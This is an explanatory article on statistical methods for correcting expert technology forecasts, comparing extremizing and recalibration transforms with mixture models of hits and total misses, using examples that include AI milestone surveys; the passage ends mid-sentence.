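# Correcting expert technology forecasts: simple debiasing transforms versus mixture models

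## Forecasts, errors and the two kinds of correction

Governments, companies and researchers ask experts when a technology will arrive, how likely it is to work, or what it will cost. The answers are often wrong, so there is reason to correct them before relying on them. One remedy is to train the experts, but *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes training as difficult and often impractical, despite some successes. The alternative is to adjust the experts' numbers, based on how earlier forecasts turned out. The right adjustment depends on what kind of mistake experts make.

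In a 2016 survey about 32 narrow tasks, machine-learning researchers rated playing the video game Angry Birds at a human level the easiest for AI. They gave it a 90% chance of happening within six or ten years, depending on the wording of the question (Grace, 2017). They also gave it even odds of happening within four years, but *atari early*, a follow-up post from 2019 or later, reported that it had not happened yet. In August 2025, *DeepPHY* (2025) still used 34 levels of the game to test physical reasoning in AI agents, though that does not prove that people still play it better. If the ten years ran out in mid-2026 with no system at human level, we would need to work out what had gone wrong with the forecast.

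Possibly nothing. If a panel's 90% forecasts are sound, one in ten of them should fail, and this may have been the one.

The panel may instead have understood what the task required but underestimated how long the work would take, so its forecast was too early. The correction is then a shift that multiplies every horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it names) by, say, 1.5, which moves the 90% chance from year ten to year fifteen.

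The panel could instead have been too confident. Suppose its timing was as good as anyone's, but events to which such panels give a 90% probability happen only 75% of the time. The correction should then lower the 90% and leave the date unchanged.

The panel may instead have been wrong about the whole technical path. Perhaps the researchers assumed that methods that had worked on other games would work on this one, but the methods failed. In that case the 90% held no information about the outcome, and neither shifting nor discounting it could correct the forecast. Since nobody knows beforehand which forecasts have this problem, the correction has to assign it some probability in every forecast.

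These corrections conflict. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checked the same survey's forecasts after five and a half years. Its author judged that AI had moved faster than the experts forecast in text generation and coding, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. Delaying every date would therefore improve the game-playing forecasts but worsen the coding ones. It would also push back the forecast for proving publishable theorems, which AI systems now do, though the surveyed researchers did not expect this within ten years under either wording of the question.

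### Three forms of forecast and how to score them

The simplest forecast is a probability for a yes/no question, such as whether a technology will exist by 2036. Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and observed frequencies. If an expert gives 70% to twenty events and fourteen of them happen, she is calibrated at 70%. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one failed milestone is weak evidence of poor calibration. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who gives rain its yearly average frequency every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore describe the goal as maximizing sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, subject to calibration.

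Most of the simple corrections work on log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the forecast probability. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log odds are ln 9, or 2.20. At 50% the log odds are 0, and at 10% they are −2.20. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, so the step from 90% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 90%.

Two scores are commonly used for yes/no forecasts. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery's version sums over both outcomes and carries a minus sign, so their figures are negative and twice the size.) The log score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is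 better. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, the two big public forecasting sites, use the Brier score and the log score respectively, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

| Stated probability | Log odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
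| 90% | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the probability given to what happened, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect only 0.58 by saying 70%, but 0.70 by saying 100%.

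A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Guarding against confident failures therefore matters much more under the log score, and which of two corrections performs better can depend on the score used.

A forecast can also be a date or a distribution over dates. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected such forecasts from 82 experts at and around the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For each development, they worked out the year by which an expert thought it had a 50% chance of happening. For some developments they also asked for the 90% year, which was typically about 1.8 times as far away, so a 50% chance within ten years would correspond to a 90% chance within eighteen.

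A distribution over arrival dates amounts to a yes/no forecast, for every date, of whether the technology will have arrived by then. The continuous ranked probability score, in its lower-is-better form, adds up the squared errors of these forecasts over time. If an expert names the single year 2030 and the technology arrives in 2036, the score is just the error, 6 years. If she had put half her probability on 2030 and half on 2040, the squared error would be 0.25 throughout the ten years between them, for a score of 2.5 years.

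Technology forecasts are harder to correct than weather forecasts. If a technology has not arrived yet, an analyst can score only the forecast dates that have already passed. Some experts also answer "never", as many of Gordon and Helmer's did for developments such as a military force on the Moon. The distribution then has no finite average, and the analyst has to pick a cut-off year. An analyst can also easily mistake an effect of the question's wording for a bias of the experts. Experts can be asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year, and both questions should trace the same curve. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked both ways, and Grace found that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years, depending on the question.

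The third form is a range for a quantity, such as the cost of a battery in 2035. The basic check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the ranges. In an example from outside technology, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) collected expert ranges that should have contained the outcome 75% of the time, but on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. Experts can raise their coverage just by giving very wide ranges, so Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty when the truth lies outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range. An expert who gives $100 to $200 when the truth is $90 scores 100 + 10 × 10 = 200, where lower is better. A range of $80 to $220 would have scored 140, its width, because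 it contains the truth.

### The two hypotheses

On one account, optimism, reluctance to give extreme numbers and missing information distort experts' judgement in much the same way each time, so a function fitted to old forecasts will correct new ones. The function may be a shift, a recalibration curve or extremizing. A recalibration curve replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which events given that probability have happened. Extremizing multiplies the log odds by a number above 1, which moves a probability away from 50% (or another chosen pivot). All three assume that the forecast contains the right information in distorted form.

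On the other account, most forecasts are roughly right, but some are total misses, where the expert's answer is unrelated to the outcome. This can happen when the approach the expert had in mind stalls or a different one overtakes it. Misses can't be distinguished from hits in advance, so a mixture model applies the same correction to every forecast. The expert's number gets weight 1 − e, where e is an assumed miss rate, and the remaining weight e goes to a base rate b, the frequency of success in some comparable class of technologies.

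Both accounts can be true, since a panel can usually be three years early and occasionally be completely wrong. But they imply different patterns of error. Regular errors should form a single cluster, shifted or stretched relative to the truth, whereas a mix of hits and misses should form a tight core with some outcomes scattered far from it.

### One expert or many

The right correction depends heavily on whether a forecast comes from one person or many. Individual judges are mostly overconfident, according to Han and Budescu's summary of the literature, but when many judges' probabilities are averaged, moving the average closer to 0 or 1 often improves it.

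*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which the average of two forecasts can need correcting even though neither expert made a mistake. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and two experts must each give the probability that tomorrow's flip lands heads. Each sees one practice flip land heads and correctly says 2/3, so their average is 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3. If they watched separate flips, there have been two heads, and the right answer is 3/4. Moving from 2/3 to 3/4 means multiplying the log odds by about 1.58, so the correct extremizing factor is 1.58 for separate flips and 1 (no extremizing) for the same flip. The average is too low for separate flips because averaging ignores the fact that the experts knew different things.

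This is why a correction factor fitted to pooled forecasts should not be applied to a single expert's forecast, or vice versa. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticizes the usual practice of averaging forecasts under a model that probably does not fit how people form them, then making an ad hoc adjustment to the result. Han and Budescu report that, in a comparison by Turner and colleagues, adjusting each expert's forecast first and then averaging the log odds improved accuracy the most.

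Pooling forecasts given as ranges or distributions partly corrects overconfidence. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) scored people's stated distributions against the true answers, which tended to fall in the tails. He tried different ways of combining the distributions to deal with this, and averaging the probability densities worked best. Only 4 of the 31 participants outscored the consensus.

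Pooling does not, however, correct a shared miss, in which many experts are wrong because they rely on the same false assumption. Close agreement in a panel is therefore a reason to extremize if the experts reached it from separate evidence, but it adds little to a single expert's forecast if they all read the same papers and extrapolated the same trend.

### Two meanings of "mixture"

Statisticians use the word "mixture" for any weighted average of distributions, and two quite different averages come up here.

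A mixture over opinions represents doubt about which expert to believe. If one expert centres her forecast on 2035 and another on 2060, the plain average of their distributions, usually called the linear pool, has two humps. A mixture over outcomes, hit or miss, represents the chance that a forecast is worthless, which may be true of both experts at once. The term "mixture model" is best kept for this second kind.

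A linear pool and a mixture model give different results when experts agree. If five experts all forecast 90%, the linear pool is also 90%, because there are no differences of opinion to average. A mixture model still gives a lower probability, because all five experts can be wrong together.

Published charts can make a range of expert opinions look like a probability range. Gordon and Helmer's bar for controlled fusion power runs from 1980 to 2000, with a median of 1986. It shows the spread of the years by which panelists thought fusion had a 50% chance of arriving. A quarter of the panel gave a year before 1980, and a quarter gave a year after 2000. The bar does not show how unsure each panelist was.

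### Opposite directions

Extremizing a panel forecast of 90% with a factor of 1.5 raises the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96.4%. A mixture model with an illustrative miss rate of 10% and an illustrative base rate of 30% lowers the same forecast to 84%. Extremizing lowers a forecast of 5% to 1.2%, while the mixture model raises it to 7.5%. The two methods move a forecast in the same direction only when it lies between the base rate and 50%.

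A recalibration curve fitted to overconfident forecasts would also lower the 90% forecast, so the direction of the change is not enough to distinguish it from a mixture. Extremizing raises the forecast to 96.4%, while the mixture lowers it to 84%. If the event happens, the extremized forecast beats the mixture's by 0.14 on the log score. If it does not, the extremized forecast loses by 1.50, nearly eleven times as much. Extremizing is therefore the better policy on the log score only if events like this one happen more than about 92% of the time. On the Brier score, the break-even point is about 90%.

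## How shifts, extremizing and recalibration curves work

### Moving dates and moving probabilities

An analyst who thinks experts forecast too early can add a fixed number of years to each date or multiply each horizon, the time from the forecast to the predicted date, by a fixed factor. For a forecast made in 2000 that a technology will arrive in 2010, adding five years and multiplying by 1.5 both give 2015. At other horizons the results differ. A forecast of 2002 becomes 2007 with the fixed delay but 2003 with the factor, and a forecast of 2040 becomes 2045 with the delay but 2060 with the factor. A fixed delay makes sense when experts leave out a step of roughly constant length, such as safety approval, while a factor makes sense when they misjudge the pace of the work, because that error grows with the horizon.

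If the expert gave a whole distribution, where F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, a delay of c years replaces F(t) with F(t − c), and multiplying times by k replaces it with F(t/k). The delay leaves no chance of arrival in the first c years, even for a technology that is nearly finished. Neither rule changes the probability that the technology never arrives.

To estimate the factor, an analyst can divide the actual horizon of each old forecast by the forecast horizon and take the median ratio. This works even if some of the technologies have not arrived yet, as long as the analyst knows that their ratios will end up above the median.

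For a yes/no forecast, which has no date to move, the shift adds a constant τ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^τ. Setting τ = −0.69 halves the odds, so 90% becomes 82%, 50% becomes 33% and 10% becomes 5%.

The two kinds of shift are the same when the log odds of arrival rise in a straight line with the logarithm of time, as they do in a log-logistic distribution. Multiplying the horizon by k then subtracts the same constant from the log odds at every date. For Gordon and Helmer's panel, whose 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, a factor of 1.5 would subtract about 1.5. A date to which an expert gave 90% would drop to 66%, and a date to which she gave 50% would drop to 18%. If her 90% year were three times as far away as her 50% year, the same factor would subtract only 0.8. A horizon shift therefore lowers the log odds more for confident experts, whose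 50% and 90% years are closer together, so no single τ can reproduce it for a whole panel.

### The two-parameter transform

Adding a slope γ to the shift gives a transform that forecasting researchers use widely:

log odds of t(p) = γ × (log odds of p) + τ

In terms of probabilities, t(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), where δ = e^τ. If τ is 0, a γ above 1 extremizes around 50% and a γ below 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. If γ is 1, the transform is a pure shift.

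| Stated probability | γ = 1.5, τ = 0 | γ = 0.7, τ = 0 | γ = 1, τ = −0.69 | γ = 1.5, τ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% | 78% | 64% | 54% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 82% | 98% |

The last column leaves 20% where it was and pushes everything else away from it. Whenever γ differs from 1, exactly one probability strictly between 0% and 100% stays put, the one whose log odds are τ/(1 − γ). That probability is the pivot, and choosing τ amounts to choosing it. With a pivot b, the transform is

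log odds of t(p) = log odds of b + γ × (log odds of p − log odds of b)

Fitting γ and τ requires old forecasts with known outcomes. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, choose the values that make the observed outcomes most likely, which is a form of logistic regression with the forecast's log odds as the only predictor. The shift makes the average forecast match the share of events that happened. The slope spreads the forecasts out if they separated events from non-events well, and contracts them if they did not. The method assumes that outcomes are independent, but technology outcomes are often linked because one stalled component can delay ten products. Thirty resolved forecasts may therefore carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

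Even with independent outcomes, the slope can be hard to estimate. Guthrie and Franck spread forecasts of home wins in ice hockey as far as they could while keeping a given probability that the set was calibrated. Lowering that probability from 99% to 95% let them widen the range from 26–78% to 10–91%. The game results fitted both sets of forecasts almost equally well, though a bettor would act on them very differently. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online essay, raises the related concern that extremizing adds a free parameter for the analyst to choose. The remedy is to test the transform on forecasts that were not used to choose γ.

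Han and Budescu extended the one-parameter version to distributions over ranges of values. An expert divides her probability among C bins, and the pivot becomes 1/C, the probability someone who knew nothing would give each bin. They fitted γ to forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from a European Central Bank survey. The median γ was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, but a minority of very large values pulled the averages above 5.

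Han and Budescu fitted a separate γ to each forecast once its outcome was known, so luck accounts for much of that scatter. Their γ also changes both the spread and the median, because they applied the transform to cumulative probabilities with a pivot of one-ninth, far from the middle. For one inflation forecaster the best γ was 0.62, which should make her forecast more cautious. It also cut her probability of a value in the lowest five bins from 65% to 40%, which moved her median up a bin. For arrival dates, where the aim is to tell an early forecast from an overconfident one, an analyst should set the pivot for cumulative probabilities at 50%, so that γ changes the spread without moving the median date.

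### Beta curves and free-form curves

In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting proposed an alternative that replaces p with B(p), the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. When both parameters are 1, the curve is a straight diagonal and leaves p unchanged. When they are equal and above 1, the curve is S-shaped and extremizes around 50%. Unequal values make the curve asymmetric.

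The choice between the beta curve and the log-odds transform matters little for moderate forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) found a log-odds curve with γ = 2.5 hard to distinguish from a beta curve with both parameters at 5. The two curves turn a 70% forecast into 89% and 90%, respectively. They differ more in the tails. For a 95% forecast, the chance that the event does not happen is about 1 in 1,600 under the log-odds curve and 1 in 30,000 under the beta curve. If the event does not happen, the log scores are −7.4 and −10.3, respectively.

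The beta curve extends easily to arrival dates. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) applies it point by point to an average of cumulative distributions, and notes that it also works for a single expert's distribution. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the same formula on forecasts of the time until an event, which is the form of a technology forecast. Its description of the result as calibrated is too strong. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) points out that one beta curve is flexible enough to correct the spread of the outcome percentiles, but that full calibration requires them to be uniform, so it blends several beta curves.

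The most flexible option is to estimate the curve from data without assuming its shape. Guthrie and Franck describe methods that sort forecasts into bins and replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression, a related standard method, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. These methods can reproduce shapes that a two-parameter curve cannot, including the straight line that a mixture model implies. But they need many resolved forecasts. If a panel gave 90% to only five events and all five happened, binning turns every future 90% into 100%, and the log score is infinitely bad if even one of those later events doesn't happen.

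Any rising curve keeps the forecasts in their original order. If a panel rated fusion power likelier than a room-temperature superconductor, fusion will still have the higher probability after recalibration, so these methods cannot correct a panel that ranked the two in the wrong order.

### Why the average of calibrated experts is too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is not calibrated. The average is too close to the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity.

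The two-expert case shows why. A forecaster who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, and a calibrated forecaster who knows more departs from it further and more often. The variance of calibrated forecasts therefore measures how much information they use. For such forecasts, the covariance with the outcome equals the variance. Now average the two experts. The average keeps the mean of their two covariances with the outcome, but its variance is smaller, because disagreements partly cancel. If D is the mean squared difference between the experts' forecasts and V is the variance of their average, the best straight line from the average to the outcome has the slope

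1 + D/(4V)

The slope is above 1 unless the experts always agree, so the average should move away from the base rate. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for whole distributions, showing that the linear pool of calibrated experts is more underconfident when they disagree more. Averaging the experts' dates at each probability level, instead of their probabilities at each date, gives a sharper distribution that is still underconfident.

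The slope formula doesn't use outcomes, so if the experts are calibrated, their disagreements across a set of comparable questions indicate how far to extremize, even before any of the forecasts has come due. That would be valuable for technologies with thirty-year horizons.

The condition is hard to meet, though, because individual experts are often overconfident, which means their forecasts vary more than their information justifies. This excess variance counteracts the underconfidence that averaging produces. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites work by Hora in which a linear pool of overconfident forecasts was better calibrated than the individual forecasts. For a panel like that, the right slope could be 1 or lower.

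Random error is another reason to extremize. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, start from the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the right answer is 95% and three judges miss it by −1.5, 0 and +1.5 on the log-odds scale. They report 81%, 95% and 99%, which average 92%, because the same log-odds error moves a forecast further towards 50% than towards 100%. The median is still 95%, and so is the forecast from averaging the log odds.

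Their other reason for extremizing is that each judge allows for what she does not know, including things other judges know. This caution affects the mean, the median and the average log odds alike, so comparing the mean with the median helps separate the two causes. An analyst who already uses the median has removed most of the error effect, and any remaining extremizing has to be justified by the claim that the experts know different things.

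### Two coins and two exponents

That claim can justify quite different amounts of extremizing. In the example of the coin of unknown bias, two forecasters who have seen separate flips each report 2/3, and their combined evidence supports 3/4. Both probabilities come from Laplace's rule, which says that if every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of another head after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Moving from 2/3 to 3/4 raises the odds from 2 to 3, so the exponent is ln 3/ln 2, about 1.58. The slope formula, which works on plain probabilities, gives 1.5, and moving 1.5 times the distance from 1/2 to 2/3 does reach 3/4.

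*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a different coin example. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and each expert gives the probability that it is two-headed. The starting probability is 1/2, or odds of 1. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so an expert who sees one head doubles the odds to 2, a probability of 2/3. If two experts each see a head on separate flips, their combined evidence doubles the odds twice, to 4, a probability of 4/5. This equals one expert's odds raised to an exponent of 2. If both experts saw the same flip, the combined probability stays at 2/3 and the exponent is 1.

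| Experts who each report 2/3 | Same flip, either coin | Separate flips, coin of unknown bias | Separate flips, basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 86% | 97% |

When five experts each see separate flips, the exponent is 2.58 for the coin of unknown bias and 5 for the basket. The basket's is higher because its question has a fixed answer that each new flip helps to settle, whereas tomorrow's flip of the coin stays partly random however many practice flips the experts watch. Some technology questions resemble the basket, such as whether a reported physical effect is real. Whether a product will be on sale by 2035 is more like the coin, because it also depends on funding decisions and accidents that nobody can observe yet. An exponent fitted to geopolitical tournaments need not carry over to either kind of question.

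The reports themselves don't reveal which case applies. Two experts at 2/3 look the same whether the right answer is 67%, 75% or 80%.

### How overlap sets the amount

Satopää and colleagues built a model to describe the cases between separate and identical evidence. They picture all the information about an event as a pool of small particles, some counting for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a fraction δ of the pool and gives the correct probability on that basis. Any two forecasters share a fraction λ of what each sees. For N forecasters who between them see a fraction δ′ of the pool, the typical factor by which to extremize is

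N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′))

The factor multiplies the average forecast on the probit scale, which converts probabilities to points on a normal curve and behaves much like log odds. For example, suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and their average on that scale corresponds to 70%. If they share nothing, the factor is 2.65 and the combined forecast is 92%. If they share half of what each sees, the factor falls to 1.50 and the combined forecast to 78%. If they see the same things, the combined forecast stays at 70%.

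Under this model, extremizing should increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and decrease with collaboration and the difficulty of the problem. But according to Han and Budescu, Baron and colleagues found that groups of experts needed less extremizing than groups of non-experts. This would happen if experts made smaller random errors and read the same literature.

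The formula gives only the centre of a wide distribution of ideal factors. On a particular question, the ideal factor can be almost anything, even negative, because the particles that nobody shares may happen to point against the average. Unless the forecasters all know the same things, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked how much improvement an analyst can guarantee by combining forecasts without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. They start from the prior, the forecast someone would make with no expert's information, and measure what share of the possible reduction in squared error a method is certain to achieve. Without restrictions on the experts' information, no method can guarantee any improvement. For example, suppose two experts each see a separate random bit and must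 forecast whether the bits differ. Each has to say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that new evidence is worth less the more one already has.

| Experts | Follow one at random | Average them | Average, then extremize from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |

The extremizing rule here multiplies the distance between the average forecast and the prior by a constant, which is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five. If two experts both give a probability of 2/3 and the prior is 50%, the rule gives 72%. The constant never exceeds √3 (about 1.73), however large the panel, because the same rule has to work both for experts with separate evidence, where a large factor is right, and for experts who all saw the same evidence, where the right factor is 1.

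Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that an analyst who doesn't know the prior cannot do substantially better than plain averaging, so the case for extremizing depends on having a pivot. They designed their rule for quantities in general, so it can produce impossible probabilities. With a prior of 50%, it would move a five-expert average of 90% to 111%. For probabilities near 0% or 100%, an analyst has to extremize in log odds, which their guarantee does not cover.

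### Rare events need their own pivot

Many transforms use 50% as the pivot, which is reasonable for questions that could easily go either way. Satopää and Ungar give an example where this fails. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, the forecasts for tomorrow average 30%. Extremizing around 50% lowers the forecast, even though the forecasters went above the base rate and so evidently have some reason to expect rain.

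The choice of pivot can change the result a lot. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 20% base rate of rain, see separate evidence, and both arrive at 30%. Each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.71. Applying both pieces to the base rate gives 42%, which is what the two-parameter transform gives with an exponent of 2 and a pivot of 20%. With the same exponent and a pivot of 50%, the transform gives 16%, which is below the base rate.

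Bold technology milestones are reached far less than half the time. If one in ten comparable proposals succeeds within fifteen years, a panel that gives a new one a 30% chance is being optimistic, and pooling separate reasons for optimism should raise the figure. But there is no standard record of how often such proposals succeed, so an analyst has to choose which past ones are comparable. The panel's 30% goes up if the chosen group has a 10% success rate and down if it has a 40% success rate.

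### When to move towards the base rate

Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing relative to the base rate. A combined forecast extremizes the average if it lies further from the base rate in the same direction. Otherwise it anti-extremizes. They argue that extremizing is usually right because every expert's forecast already contains the base rate, so averaging several forecasts gives the base rate too much weight. Evidence that all the experts share but the analyst lacks works against extremizing, because the average counts it more than once.

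In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a loan will default. Every default rate is equally likely at the start, and each expert sees the results of two earlier loans. One saw two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default. The other saw one default and one repayment and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three defaulted, and Laplace's rule gives 4/6, or 67%, so the analyst should extremize the average. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, since the first expert saw only defaults. They then saw three loans in total, two of which defaulted, and the rule gives 3/5, or 60%. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice.

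Extremizing can still be right when experts share evidence. If both experts report 75% and have one loan in common, they have seen three defaults in three loans between them, and the answer is 80%, compared with 83% for four separate loans. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that as experts share more of their evidence, the right amount of extremizing shrinks and anti-extremizing becomes correct for a wider range of reports. In a version of their model with normally distributed evidence, anti-extremizing is correct for some reports even when the experts share no evidence. With a base rate of 19%, for example, reports of 36% and 11% average 23%, but the correct combination is 22%.

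The model assumes that the experts are calibrated. If they are not, Lichtendahl and colleagues would recalibrate each forecast before combining them. A panel of overconfident specialists who attend the same conferences may therefore need two corrections, both of which leave its forecast less extreme than standard extremizing would.

### Pools on the wrong side

The main objection to extremizing is that it makes a bad forecast worse. If a panel averages 60% and the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast to 69% (an exponent of 2) increases the error.

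A single event is weak evidence for this objection, because even a perfectly calibrated 60% forecast is on the wrong side of 50% four times in ten. Raising the forecast to 69% improves both the expected Brier score and the expected log score if events that get 60% from such panels happen more than about 65% of the time. The objection is serious when panels are on the wrong side of 50% across a whole class of questions.

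Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, study how extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Forecasters may all start out believing that a false statement is 70% likely to be true. Each then receives some private evidence against it, and their average forecast falls to 60%. Extremizing around 50% with an exponent of 2 pushes that average up to 69%, even though the evidence should lower it. Using 70% as the pivot would give 49% instead, but the analyst doesn't know the forecasters' starting belief.

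Peker and Wilkening estimate the shared starting belief from meta-beliefs, meaning each person's guess at the average answer of the others. Someone with no private evidence gives the starting belief as her own answer and expects the others' average to be the same. Someone whose evidence has moved her away from it expects the others to have moved less. So if the analyst fits a straight line that predicts meta-beliefs from people's own answers, the starting belief is the point on the line where the two are equal. If the predicted meta-belief is 0.35 + 0.5 × (own answer), that point is 0.35/(1 − 0.5), or 70%.

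The test used 910 true-or-false tasks with known answers, about science, US state capitals, American football and the prices of artworks. Groups of roughly 80 to 100 people answered each one. The table shows how many tasks were ones in which moving away from the pivot meant moving away from the truth.

| Pivot | True statements moved the wrong way | False statements moved the wrong way | All |
|---|---|---|---|
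| 50% | 21 of 437 | 263 of 473 | 284 of 910 |
| Estimated starting belief | 167 of 437 | 40 of 473 | 207 of 910 |

Errors fell from 31% to 23% of tasks, and the transformed probabilities were better calibrated, particularly with exponents of 3 and 3.5. But the method did better on false statements partly by doing much worse on true ones. The participants tended to believe whatever they read, and a higher pivot corrects for that. A panel that assesses new technologies may have the same tendency. However, the participants were ordinary people answering quiz questions, not making forecasts, and the results come from a preliminary draft. An analyst also can't ask the respondents of an old survey the extra question.

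Powell, Satopää, MacKay and Tetlock's skew-adjusted extremized mean doesn't need the extra question. It treats skew in the forecasts themselves as a possible sign of a well-informed minority. If most of a panel is near 65% and a few members are at 10%, the distribution has a long lower tail, and the method uses that skew to adjust the average before extremizing. But skew can have other causes. Forecasts near 90% have more room below than above, so random error alone gives them a long lower tail, and a few careless respondents can do the same. An analyst therefore needs resolved questions to learn how much weight to give the skew.

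Both repairs work only if someone in the panel has evidence that points the right way. When all the experts are wrong in the same direction, nobody has that evidence. If every expert says 90% and expects everyone else to say 90%, there is no slope to fit or skew to measure, and any pivot below 90% pushes the forecast even higher.

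## How a mixture of hits and total misses works

If all members of a panel make the same mistake, their answers do not show it. A mixture model therefore adds a probability, taken from a source other than those answers, that the forecast is worthless.

### A straight line with a floor and a ceiling

Suppose an expert gives an event probability p. If her forecast is a hit, which has probability 1 − e, the event has the chance she stated. If it is a total miss, which has probability e, the event has only its base-rate chance b. Adding the two cases gives the corrected probability:

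c(p) = (1 − e) × p + e × b

The corrected probability is a straight-line function of the expert's forecast p. A forecast equal to the base rate b doesn't change, and every other forecast moves a fraction e of the way towards b. The corrected probability therefore always lies between e × b and 1 − e + e × b. With e = 0.2 and b = 0.3, these limits are 6% and 86%. A 95% forecast becomes 0.8 × 95% + 6% = 82%, and a 2% forecast becomes 7.6%. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 moves the same two forecasts in the opposite direction, to 98.8% and 0.3%.

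| Stated probability | Mixture (e = 0.2, b = 0.3) | Extremized (γ = 1.5) | Contracted (γ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| 70% | 62% | 78% | 64% |
| 95% | 82% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 86% | 99.997% | 99.2% |

The last column shows the usual correction for overconfidence, a log-odds transform with a slope below 1. Between 2% and 95% it never differs from the mixture by more than seven points, so the two are hard to tell apart. The gap widens near certainty. When an expert goes from 99% to 99.9%, the expert's odds rise tenfold and the transformed odds rise about fivefold, but the mixture only goes from 85.2% to 85.9%, because greater confidence doesn't reduce the chance of a total miss.

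The ceiling limits the penalty when a near-certain forecast is wrong. If an event that got 99.9% fails to happen, the log score is −6.9 for the stated forecast and −2.0 for the corrected one. When such an event does happen, the corrected forecast scores slightly worse, at −0.15 instead of roughly zero.

Perception researchers use the same line for people who sometimes stop paying attention during an experiment. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes how these lapses compress the curve of correct responses vertically without otherwise changing its shape. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* fits the curve's floor and ceiling separately. It counts errors as lapses only if they persist however easy the task becomes, because errors on trials that are only fairly easy can have other causes. The equivalent evidence for forecasts would be a failure rate that stops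 falling as the stated probability approaches 100%.

With a single miss rate, the mixture keeps forecasts in their original order, as a recalibration curve does. The order can change if an analyst assigns higher miss rates to the forecasts they trust less. With a base rate of 30%, a 90% forecast for an untried technology with a miss rate of 40% becomes 66%, while an 80% forecast for a familiar one with a miss rate of 10% becomes 75%.

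### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, derived the same formula for a different problem, the safety of experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability anyone should care about is

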